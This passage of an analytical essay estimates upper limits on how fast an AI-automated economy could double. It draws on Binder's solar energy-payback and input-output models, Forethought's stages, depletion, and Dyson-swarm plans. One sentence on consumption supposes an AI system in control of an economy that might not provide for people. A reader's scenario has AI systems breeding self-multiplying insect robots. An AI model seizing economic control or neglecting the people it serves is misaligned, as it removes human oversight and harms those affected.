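| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

Batteries next to solar panels save more energy than they require if the transmission line is longer than a threshold somewhere between 500 and 1,000 kilometers. They spread the flow of power over the whole day. Without them, the line carries no power at night and about three times its average power at noon. Because resistive losses rise with the square of the current, a line without batteries needs about 2.5 times as much conductor to keep its losses the same as those of a line with them.

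### Correcting for delays

The 1/T limit assumes that energy spent on a new panel produces power at once. In practice there is a lag while factories make the parts and robots install them, and meanwhile the economy keeps growing. Consider equipment that will start working after a lag ℓ. By then an economy growing at rate λ will be e^(λℓ) times as large, and it will be adding equipment e^(λℓ) times as fast as today. The energy it has to commit now is larger by the same factor. That energy can't exceed what the economy produces, so the fastest possible growth satisfies

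λ × T × (average of e^(λℓ)) = 1

where the average gives more weight to steps that use more energy.

For the design with storage and a 1,000-kilometer line, T is 10.4 days and the average lag is 2.4 days. Without the lag, the maximum growth rate would be 1/10.4, or 0.096 per day, and the doubling time would be 7.2 days. With the lag, the maximum growth rate is 0.0795 per day, since 0.0795 × 10.4 × e^(0.0795 × 2.4) = 1. The doubling time rises to 8.7 days.

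The average lag is short because Binder assumes that the factories are close together and that materials never wait for robots. Refining copper takes a week, but the parts that need refined copper or nickel use only about 4% of the energy. About two-thirds of the energy goes into things that robots can install in a day or two, counting the wait for sunrise.

Lags matter more as the payback time gets shorter. At the Gibbs floor, a system without storage or long power lines would repay its energy in 0.4 days, which would allow a growth rate of 827 per year if there were no lag. An average lag of 1.4 days cuts this to 278 per year.

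### Why the design uses solar power

Binder estimates that solar, nuclear and fossil-fuel systems could all repay their energy in days to weeks at the limits of physics. The design uses solar power because fossil fuels would run out and release vast amounts of carbon dioxide, while nuclear stations take a long time to build, and fusion stations would probably take even longer.

Without a construction lag, reactors with a payback time of ten days could double in a week. But if their builders had to commit the energy an average of 2.5 years before a reactor produced any power, the lag formula implies that reactors could double no faster than about every six months.

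Long construction times are a good reason to leave nuclear power out of a practical design, but not out of an upper bound. If robots could reduce the average lag to 60 days, the reactors in this example could double every 29 days, and smaller ones might double faster. One reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* expected fusion to outperform solar power if AIs far more capable than people were abundant. Nobody has published a fast-growing nuclear design in comparable detail, so the solar figures can't rule this out.

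### Adding the energy needed for factories

So far the calculation includes the energy that goes into panels, batteries and power lines, but not the energy needed to build the factories that make them. This omission hardly matters in an ordinary economy, where the energy used to build a factory is spread over decades of output. It matters more in an economy that doubles every few weeks, because most factories are then only a few weeks old and the energy used to build them has been spread over much less output.

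Binder measures the size of this effect with a breakeven time for each kind of plant. The breakeven time is the energy used to build the plant divided by the energy embodied in its yearly output. For example, an aluminum smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes 810 tonnes of metal a year. That metal embodies 62 terajoules, so the cell's breakeven time is about 16 days.

If production grows at rate λ, the number of smelting cells has to grow at λ too. For each joule that goes into aluminum, the economy therefore has to spend another λ × 16 days on new cells. Adding up such terms for every step gives a total payback time of

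T = T₀ + Kλ

where T₀ is the payback time without factories. K is the sum, over all the steps, of each step's contribution to T₀ multiplied by its breakeven time. Because λT = 1 at the fastest possible growth,

Kλ² + T₀λ = 1

Binder estimated breakeven times for 36 processes. Five of them account for 70% of K in the design with storage and a 1,000-kilometer line.

| Process | Contribution to T₀ (days) | Breakeven time (days) | Contribution to K (days²) |
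|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 29 |
| Making silicon power switches | 0.12 | 151 | 17 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 8 |
| Making battery catalyst | 0.05 | 150 | 8 |
| The other 31 processes | 6.5 | – | 46 |
| Total | 10.4 | – | 154 |

The quadratic formula then gives the growth rate:

154λ² + 10.4λ − 1 = 0

λ = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154)

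λ = (−10.4 + 26.9) / 308

λ = 0.0536 per day, or about 20 per year

doubling time = 0.693 / 0.0536 = 12.9 days

At this rate Kλ is 8.3 days, so factories raise the payback time from 10.4 to 18.7 days. A much simpler argument by lorentz manifold gives a similar result. The machines that use the power probably take about as much energy to build as the panels that supply it, so an automated system's doubling time should be roughly twice its panels' payback time.

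The last correction is for the time it takes to build the factories. Most would take two to three weeks, and the hottest up to five, because their linings crack if they warm up too quickly. Binder assumes that each plant uses energy at a constant rate while robots build it. A single lag of 12 days for all the factories gives nearly the same result:

10.4λ × e^(2.4λ) + 154λ² × e^(12λ) = 1

λ = 0.0437 per day, or about 16 per year

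doubling time = 0.693 / 0.0437 = 15.9 days

Binder gives four versions of the design:

| Design | T₀ (days) | K (days²) | Doubling time without lags (days) | Doubling time with lags (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line, no storage | 1.7 | 77 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| No line, with storage | 4.3 | 66 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 443 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 | 154 | 13 | 16 |

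A factory that sits beside its panels and runs only by day has one-sixth the direct payback time of the worked example. But its doubling time falls only from 16 to 9.2 days, because most of its energy now goes into building more factories. Improving the panels alone any further would therefore have little effect.

These results assume that materials move between steps without delay. Most pass through two or three stages of transport, so a delay at each stage counts two or three times. Binder finds that even with a 12-day delay at every stage, the shortest doubling times for all four designs stay between about ten days and a month.

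### A check against present-day factories

Binder designed the lightest plants that could do each job for a year, so their breakeven times might be unrealistic. To check, he compared the breakeven times of the ten most important plants with those of similar US industries in 2017. Seven of the US industries took between 1 and 6 times as long as Binder's plants to break even, and two took less time. Trucking took 19 times as long, because Binder's vehicles work around the clock.

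He also priced the materials for the solar energy system and ran them through the tables for the US economy, assuming that factories and their suppliers would need as much equipment as they do now. The doubling time without lags rose from 13 to 32 days. Part of the increase comes from heavier factories, and part from suppliers that the solar energy system might not need.

The check is useful because it does not depend on the new plant designs. It still relies on the same thin panels and one-year batteries, so it tests only the estimates for the factories.

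Errors in those estimates also change the doubling time less than proportionally. If every factory took five times as much energy to build, K would rise from 154 to 770, but the doubling time without lags would rise only to 23 days. Slower growth gives each factory longer to repay its energy, which offsets part of the extra energy needed to build it.

### Materials that could run short

A system of this kind also needs scarce elements. The table sets the amounts needed to deliver 1 PW against world reserves.

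| Element | Needed for 1 PW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power that reserves could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 3.1 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 12 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 TW |

Reserves of cesium and iodine would run out first, at nearly 20 times the world's present electricity generation. The design uses cesium only in the perovskite, and Binder thinks a version without it should be possible. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though it is very dilute. If extracting it took a gigajoule per kilogram, 13 times as much energy as making aluminum, the payback time would rise by only about a day.

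Binder's figures suggest that copper would become a constraint before panels covered most of the world's land, although he writes that this would happen only afterward. Known copper resources of 1,500 million tonnes, which include deposits too poor to mine profitably today, would support about 1.7 PW, or panels on a little over a quarter of the land. Cables could use aluminum instead, though this would add some weight and use more energy. None of these shortages would prevent fast growth at the start, but they could slow or stop it before panels covered the available land.

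### Faster growth in nature

Living things show that much faster replication is possible. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, and duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a day or two. Both run on sunlight, so the payback formula also applies to them.

A layer of algae that absorbs most of the sunlight that hits it might contain about 5 grams of dry matter per square meter. At 20 megajoules per kilogram, this stores 100 kilojoules. Photosynthesis is at most about 5% efficient, so with 200 watts of sunlight per square meter the algae capture up to 10 watts. At that rate, they repay their energy in a little under three hours. Binder's film captures four times as much power but takes 28 hours, because each square meter embodies 40 times as much energy.

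Binder replies that algae could not power an industrial economy because they don't generate electricity, hold the shape of a large structure or carry energy over long distances. People could burn algae in power stations, but the stations and power lines would have to double too, and these can't grow as fast as algae. The comparison therefore shows that sunlight itself permits doubling in hours, but not that an industrial energy system could double that fast.

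Animals are a poorer guide to energy payback than plants because they eat energy that plants have already captured. *The Industrial Explosion* still uses them to estimate how fast robots could multiply, because it argues that a machine able to rebuild an economy would need something like a brain. Fruit flies take a week to mature and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 in eight days, doubling about once a day. Rats take about six weeks to double.

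The piece first presented these rates as an upper bound. A reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible doubling time, so machines might do better. The reply accepted this, but added that flies may lack the abilities needed to rebuild an economy, in which case machines with those abilities might double more slowly. Epoch AI fairly calls the analogy weak evidence.

Another reader suggested using the flies directly. AI systems would design insects that multiplied every two days and then merged into large biological robots. Starting with a gram of insects, 50 doublings in 100 days would produce 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms each. Even if the insects turned all their food into body mass, the last doubling would require roughly 15 TW of food, more than ten times the world's supply of human food. The insects might avoid this limit by eating wild vegetation, which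 stores far more energy, but they would then be consuming a stock that plants took years to build up.

The payback limit also provides a check on forecasts based on past trends. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates how far the doubling time for robots, initially about a year, might fall as factories gain experience from a billionfold increase in production. Its middle estimate is a few hours, and its most aggressive is less than a second. Panels with a payback time of 28 hours could not double in less than about 20 hours, even if nothing else required energy. Doubling in a few hours would require a solar power system several times lighter than Binder's, and no solar design known to be possible could double in less than a second.

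### Nanotechnology and self-copying machines

For decades, designers have proposed solar-powered machines that copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a plan that Lackner and Wendt published in 1995 for a colony of machines called auxons. The auxons would use sunlight, dirt and air to enlarge a field of solar cells and build more of themselves. Each would weigh about 20 kilograms, and making a copy would take about four and a half months.

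Freitas and Merkle suggest that replication time rises roughly with the fourth root of a machine's mass, so a machine 10,000 times heavier would take ten times as long to copy itself. If the trend held for very small machines, they would replicate very quickly. But designs fit the trend only loosely: a proposed 100-tonne lunar factory would take a year to copy itself, while a proposed space probe only four times as heavy would take 54 years. These machines are also only designs on paper, so the trend partly reflects their designers' assumptions.

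Binder thinks that nanotechnology would still face the energy limit. Batteries made atom by atom would still depend on the strength of chemical bonds, and moving power across a country would still require conductors. A system that stored and transmitted power would still take weeks to double. Machines that used power where they captured it would need neither batteries nor long-distance conductors. Only the thickness of their panels would then limit how fast they doubled, so Binder can't rule out doubling in several days.

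However, machines that work locally can run out of space. Freitas and Merkle discuss machines that sit side by side on a surface and build copies next to themselves. After a few generations, only the machines at the edge have free space to keep multiplying, so the colony grows outward at a steady speed instead of exponentially.

For a colony to keep doubling in area, its edge would have to move faster and faster. If a circular colony has radius r and its edge moves outward at speed v, its area grows at a relative rate of 2v/r. To double every three days, a colony with a radius of 1 kilometer has to expand by 115 meters a day, and one with a radius of 1,000 kilometers by 115 kilometers a day. Machines could scatter copies far ahead of the main colony, as plants do with seeds, but transporting them takes time and some energy. A colony growing this fast would probably soon spread beyond its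 local area.

### How far to trust the figure

Nobody has built the system in the worked example, and several of its parts have not been tested for long enough. Researchers have run the catalyst for its batteries for only hundreds of hours, and a year has nearly 9,000. If that catalyst failed, replacing it with simpler ones would lower the battery's efficiency from about 55% to 50%. If the batteries didn't work at all, the version without storage would still double in 23 days.

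The panels are a more serious uncertainty. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but no one has shown that such a thin film would survive a year of rain, wind and strong sunlight. If a sturdier film took ten times as much energy to make, T₀ would rise from 10.4 days to about 26, and the system could still double in weeks.

Binder used language models for much of the engineering. Claude Opus 4.7 helped with the solar design, and Claude Opus 4.8 sized the factories and estimated how long robots would take to build them. Binder gives the materials and energy for each major component, so specialists in smelting, batteries and power electronics could check these estimates. The comparison with present-day industry makes a large overall error in the factory estimates less likely.

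The calculated growth rate is an upper limit only for an economy that uses this energy system. The calculation leaves out much of the economy, including most of the industry needed for robots and computer chips. These omissions can only make the calculated rate too high, so the limit is still valid, though it may be loose.

A lighter design would raise the limit on growth. If engineers could build everything in the worked example with half the material, T₀ and K would both halve, and the doubling time without lags would fall from 13 to 8 days. Binder assumes that equipment lasts one year, which leaves room for such savings because equipment that lasted only a few months would serve a fast-growing economy almost as well. Known physics sets a minimum energy for each kilogram of material, but nobody has proved a minimum mass for a solar power system.

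## Checking the energy bound against the rest of the economy

The lightweight solar power system in Binder's design could double every 9 to 23 days, but a growing economy also needs steel, machine tools, trucks, robots and computer chips. If these take longer to multiply, they will hold back growth however fast the energy supply could expand. The standard way to calculate the combined limit is input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s.

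An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the answers, most recently for 2017. As Binder recounts, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

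Other tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds and how fast they wear out. In an economy that reinvests everything, each industry's output has three uses: materials for other industries, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment. If every industry grows at the same rate λ, then

x = Ax + Dx + λBx

where x lists the output of each industry. For each unit of output, A gives the materials used up, D the replacements, and B the equipment an industry must have in place. The largest λ that satisfies this equation is the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest steady growth an economy can reach with given production methods.

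### A two-industry example

An invented economy with two industries is small enough to solve by hand. Both industries use the same kind of machine. In a power station, each machine produces 4 units of energy a year. In a factory, each machine makes one new machine a year, using 2 units of energy. Robots do all the work, and nothing wears out.

Suppose the economy makes M new machines a year. This takes M machines in factories. It also takes 2M units of energy, which M/2 machines in power stations can supply. The economy therefore needs 1.5M machines to make M more each year, so

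λ = M / 1.5M = 0.67 per year

and it doubles about every 12 months.

Each industry also has its own growth limit. A machine in a power station takes half a year to generate the energy used to make it, so energy alone would allow growth of 2 per year. A machine in a factory takes a year to make another, which would allow growth of 1 per year. The economy grows more slowly than either limit because the two times add up, giving a growth rate of 1/(0.5 + 1), or 0.67 per year. The lower of the two limits is a valid upper bound, but it is 50% above the actual rate.

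If energy were free, growth would rise from 0.67 to 1 per year, the most that better power stations could achieve. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year, growth would fall from 0.67 to 0.57.

These rates assume that the economy already has two machines in factories for each one in a power station. If 90 of its first 100 machines were in power stations, it would start by making only 10 machines a year. Even if every new machine went into a factory, the economy would take 2.9 years to reach the two-to-one ratio, and its energy output would not rise during that time.

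If an economy starts with 90 machines in factories and 10 in power stations, the owners could put every new machine into power stations. Energy output would then grow for a while at 2 per year, three times the von Neumann rate. An analyst therefore has to check that the economy doesn't start with spare factories before using the von Neumann rate in the formula for the minimum takeoff time.

### The US economy with robots instead of workers

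In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applied this method to 398 US industries. He included about $27 trillion of privately owned equipment and buildings, and another $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities. He assumed that AI does all the work, production methods stay as they were in 2017, and there is no foreign trade.

The result depends on how many hours the factories run. The Census Bureau asks plants how much they could produce in an emergency if they ran around the clock except for maintenance. Binder also calculated a theoretical maximum that assumes no plant ever stops. He expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the two.

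Factories also have to build the robots and computers that replace the workers. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time, so it replaces about four people. A $425,000 investment in a server and its share of a data center replaces about 130 people. The table shows how the maximum annual growth rate falls as he adds these and other costs.

| Added to the model | Present hours | Emergency hours | Nonstop |
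|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much equipment for mining | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Consumption lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to about 2.2 at emergency hours, and from nine months to 1.2 years running nonstop.

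In the fastest-growing economy, construction and machinery would make up 37% of output instead of today's 6%, while robots and data centers together would make up only about 2%. In Binder's own table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers lowers the growth rate at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, which raises the doubling time from under 11 months to 18, though he writes in a later article that even such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

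Other rich countries give similar results. Using coarser tables and treating labor as free, Binder found rates from 0.39 per year for Germany to 0.68 for France, with the United States at 0.54. He set aside higher figures for Britain and Ireland because of problems with the data.

### Making energy free

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder set every energy input to zero to test how strongly energy limits growth. This version of the model leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need, which is one reason its baseline growth rate is higher, at 1.15 per year. Removing the energy inputs raises the rate only to about 1.5, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Industries such as machine tools and steel then become the main constraint.

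Each of those industries alone would allow fast growth, 12.6 per year for machine tools and 20.1 for steel. But making machine tools takes steel, making steel takes machinery, and both take buildings and transport, so the payback times accumulate as in the two-industry example.

The same reasoning explains why an economy that runs entirely on present-day solar panels can grow at only 0.48 per year. Everything except energy has a payback time of 0.67 years, which corresponds to a growth rate of 1.5 per year. Today's mix of fuels adds only 0.2 years, for a total of 0.87. Solar electricity has a payback time of about 1.6 years, which brings the total to 2.2 years and the growth rate to 0.45, close to the 0.48 in the full model. The sum is only approximate because the industries overlap.

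If the rest of the economy kept its present methods, growth could not exceed about 1.5 per year, even with a solar energy system that could double in two weeks. The other industries would have to become roughly ten times faster before that energy system limited them.

However, 1.5 per year can't replace the energy figure as an upper bound, because engineers could also redesign the other industries. Binder thinks that mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but that vehicles, robots and chips might, because their supply chains are much longer. He found these three harder to analyze from first principles than energy. The doubling time of two weeks is therefore still the best available figure for that energy system, but a whole economy could take far longer to double.

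### Depletion

A growing economy uses up its best mines first. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that halving the metal content of an ore doubles the equipment needed for mining, because miners must process twice as much rock. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Once the economy had grown fivefold, miners would be working ore with about 0.25% copper.

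This hardly affects growth, because mining is a small part of the economy. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed five times as much equipment per tonne, the maximum rate at emergency hours would fall only from 0.79 to 0.78. Binder's method stops working for copper when the rock contains less than about 0.1% copper, because the copper atoms are then locked inside ordinary minerals, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminum could replace copper in most electrical equipment.

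Oil and gas are a bigger problem. If extracting them took five times as much equipment, growth would fall to 0.58 per year. About 1.5 trillion barrels of recoverable oil remain, and Binder estimates that building an economy five times the present size with present methods would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels. Gas would run short when the economy reached eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

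At costs projected for 2030, an economy without fossil fuels could grow at 0.50 per year on nuclear power, or 0.45 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. The mining row in the earlier table is supposed to include the switch away from fossil fuels, but it lowers the growth rate at emergency hours only to 0.70, which is too small a reduction. If the owners of an automated economy refused to burn fossil fuels, its doubling time would be closer to two years than one, as Binder later acknowledged.

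### Construction delays

Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the economy grows, the more this wait slows growth. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Because builders add materials gradually, the average wait for materials is about half the construction time. Binder's table assumes six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A six-month wait for buildings alone lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.68 per year, and a two-year wait lowers it to 0.49.

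The lag formula for energy systems also applies to other equipment. A six-month lag lowers a growth rate of 1 per year to 0.70, and a growth rate of 10 per year to 2.65. With this lag, equipment that is ten times as productive therefore raises the economy's growth rate by a factor of less than four.

Present waiting times are a poor guide to these lags. *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that large power transformers take two to four years to arrive, and that high-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more, including permits and lawsuits. But making a transformer takes only about three months, according to Binder. The rest of the wait is mostly a queue, which more transformer factories could shorten. A bound should count only the time the work itself requires, though a forecast should also include queues and permits, at least for the first few years.

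### Consumption

How much people would consume is a question about their preferences. Binder uses a standard model in which an economy that could grow at λ actually grows at

(λ − ρ)/η

where ρ measures people's impatience and η how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. His results match a ρ of about 0.1 per year and an η of about 1.5. At these values, people consume nearly half of the output that could otherwise go into growth.

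Competition might push consumption lower. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice the size of the second after two years. An upper bound should assume no consumption, since an AI system in control of an economy might not provide for people.

### The first few years

The US economy today resembles the two-industry example with too few factories. It makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few of the machines that make other machines. Binder used tables for 71 industries to model the change to the fastest-growing mix, assuming a planner who picks the quickest path while keeping everyone's consumption at its present level.

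Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the planner could direct existing resources to these small industries. Energy output would take more than two years to double after full automation, because the energy industry is already large and expanding it takes a lot of equipment that other industries would first have to learn to make in quantity. With emergency hours, full reinvestment and no construction delays, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. Reasonable delays lengthen the first doubling to about four years.

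Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most. The size of the initial investment also matters less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, total output would double in about five years if investors put 13% of US economic output into automated industry each year, and in about 12 years if they put in only 0.1%. A small group of determined investors could therefore start a slower industrial takeoff.

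The two-year limit depends on present methods and roughly the present mix of industries. If companies had already built large numbers of robots and machine tools before AI could do every job, energy could double sooner.

### Better and older methods

Present methods are a poor fit for robots, since companies chose them when labor was expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster growth could be without new technology. Binder first replaces his rough allowance for delays with estimates for each industry, based on the fastest speeds anyone has demonstrated, which gives a growth rate of 0.68 per year. Removing offices, drivers' cabs, payroll departments and other things that exist for human workers raises the rate to 0.88.

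He then considers better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and using more labor in place of machinery. In his model, robots and computers cost only about 8% of the wages they replace, so using more of them makes sense. Together these changes raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 per year.

Older methods could help too, because American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines. A 1947 steel mill needed far more workers per tonne of steel than a modern one, but less equipment. Binder could compare 97 goods with at least some earlier tables, and he let the model choose the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. With only the most reliable comparisons and no facilities for human workers, the rate is 1.12 per year. Using all the comparisons and assuming better management and cheaper equipment raises it to between 1.69 and 1.84. Binder's central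 range is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The evidence is better for the lower half of this range. Leaving out offices is a safe assumption, but some estimates of how much cheaper equipment could become are guesses by the AI model Claude that aren't based on measurements.

A reader described a more radical change, making everything smaller. Many industrial processes run five times as fast when the machinery is a fifth of the size, though ovens and electric motors don't. The reader roughly calculated that the tiny economy would double in about five weeks, and it could build full-size machines once it had grown large enough. Nobody has worked out the plan industry by industry.

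### Forethought's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* divides the growth of physical production into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for instance by watching them through phone cameras and giving advice. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines can build almost anything that physics allows.

Forethought estimates that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers could become twice as productive, organizations could become three times as productive, and people who lost desk jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

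This estimate looks too high for what could happen quickly. Workers who produce ten times as much need machines, materials and energy to match, and running every US plant nonstop raises the maximum growth rate in Binder's model by a factor of only 2.3. Most of the tenfold gain could come only after factories had made more equipment.

For the second stage, Forethought estimates that robots would initially double in about a year. US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half its physical capital, so it could in principle reproduce that capital in two years. Round-the-clock operation and better management would shorten this. A second estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots would take longer, which raises this estimate to about a year.

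The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems. Forethought credits Binder and his collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method, and gives it more weight than the second. Elsewhere in the same research note, Forethought puts the initial doubling time at "a few years".

Forethought expects doublings to speed up as factories gain experience. Across the whole economy, costs halve after about three doublings of production. If robots followed this pattern and took a year to double at first, their doubling time would fall to two weeks after about 14 doublings, when there would be about 16,000 times as many of them. Forethought thinks doublings could eventually take only days or weeks. It acknowledges that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly and limit overall growth. Input-output tables provide a way to test this possibility.

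### Chips, batteries and buyers

A reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips would be a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long production times. The reader doubted that money alone could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the constraint by the fourth doubling if not the first. Someone else pointed out that the main difficulty might be the machines that print the finest patterns, and that manufacturers could expand production of older chips more easily.

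This objection is serious because the model might not show the problem. Binder said that he had not studied chips in detail and that a shortage might be hidden within a larger industry. Input-output tables record how much equipment an industry has, but not whether only one company knows how to make a crucial part of it.

The answer also depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes a figure at the center of a range that spans four orders of magnitude. If the true figure were 1,000 times higher, the data center capacity needed to replace one worker would cost about $3.3 million instead of $3,300. Binder agrees that this would slow growth considerably, but he expects the cost to fall quickly.

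Another reader objected that four hours of battery storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed. Adding four hours of storage already lowers the maximum rate for a solar economy from 0.68 to 0.45 per year at 2030 costs, and longer storage with the same batteries would lower it further. The cheap iron batteries in Binder's later design would avoid much of this reduction, if they work.

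A third reader asked who would buy the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. One reply was that factories can keep building factories without consumers, and that countries in an arms race might want them to. The reader answered that this future was very different from the economic growth people usually have in mind. The objection seems right for the later doublings, but ordinary demand would be enough for the first few. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

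Governments could also forbid or delay automation. Binder argues that a ban would not last, because any country or US state that allowed robots would grow richer and more powerful than the others. This is plausible over decades, but much less certain over the few years that matter for takeoff. A handful of governments could restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines, which would make it harder to build an automated economy elsewhere.

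Some tasks might also be impossible to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other jobs could move to it, so production could grow about twentyfold before labor ran short. This assumes that people can learn the remaining work and are willing to do it.

### Why economists expect slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that keeping a rich economy growing at 3% a year is already very hard, and that this is a reason to doubt much higher rates. It still predicts that AI will speed up science and technology.

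Binder answers that rich countries have needed new ideas to keep growing only because they could not manufacture workers. An economy that can build its own workers could grow by making more of everything it already makes.

The record of US growth gives this argument some support. BEA (2026), the US statistical agency that assembles the input-output tables, finds that growth in capital, such as equipment and buildings, has accounted for the largest share of long-term US economic growth. But businesses bought much of that equipment because new technology had made it worth having, so we can't tell from the record how much the economy would have grown without new ideas.

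The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI will do nearly all the work. Jones and Tonetti model automation as a gradual switch from labor to capital, task by task. They estimate that machines have historically taken over about 2% of the tasks people still did each year. In their main projection, growth eventually explodes, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. Their estimate of the past rate is very rough, and AI could automate work much faster than earlier machines did. If the rate stayed at 2%, people would still be doing about half their present tasks in 2060, and the rapid growth in Binder's model would not yet have begun.

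## Extending the estimate to space

An automated economy that kept doubling would soon reach Earth's energy limits. Solar panels on all the planet's land could deliver about 6 petawatts (PW) of electricity, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*. That is only about eight doublings above the world's present energy use. Fusion could supply more, but its waste heat would warm the planet. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a "Kelvin Limit", the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, and argues that more efficient technology cannot avoid it. The formula that Balbi and Lingam use puts this limit at about 220 PW, less than 14 doublings above today's energy use.

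That limit applies only to heat released on Earth. Power beamed down from orbit would warm the planet as much as power from fusion, so to avoid the limit, the machines that use the power have to be in space along with the collectors. The limit there is the Sun's total output, which is about a billion times higher.

### Exploratory engineering

Nobody can build collectors on that scale yet, so estimates of how fast they could multiply come from exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. In his equation, a rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full mass to its empty mass. To reach 11.2 kilometers per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth, a rocket with an exhaust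 speed of 4.5 kilometers per second has to weigh 12 times as much full as empty. At an exhaust speed of 2 kilometers per second, it has to weigh 270 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore recommend liquid hydrogen and oxygen over gunpowder without knowing how to build the engine.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that any task people or machines can perform can also be automated. A project's size is then no obstacle in itself, given enough time, energy and equipment for making more equipment. They expect artificial intelligence and self-copying machines within "the next few millennia". Their construction times start when those technologies exist, so they don't include the time needed to develop them. Epoch AI wants similar studies to state how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and then to estimate how long the technology itself would take to develop.

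### The plan to take Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg propose to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. Mercury is close to the Sun, rich in iron and small enough to take apart. Separating all its material against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about 78 minutes. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate that taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter would use 800 years of the Sun's output, and concludes that construction would probably last much longer than 1,000 years.

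The plan starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They power machines that dig up rock and fling it into space, where factories turn it into collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, and the machines launch more rock. The main assumptions are:

- A third of the sunlight that reaches a collector arrives at Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material, at 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
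- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning material into collectors and moving them into the right orbits takes five years.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of the planet's orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square meter, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years and 85 days, and that most of the mass would leave in the last four years.

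Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes building the collectors from Mars rather than Mercury, and estimates that they would match humanity's 2019 power use after about fifty years. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the Mercury swarm would pass that level after about 11 years. The Mars schedule also depended on a large spacecraft landing there in 2024, which did not happen.

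### Why the five-year delay sets the pace

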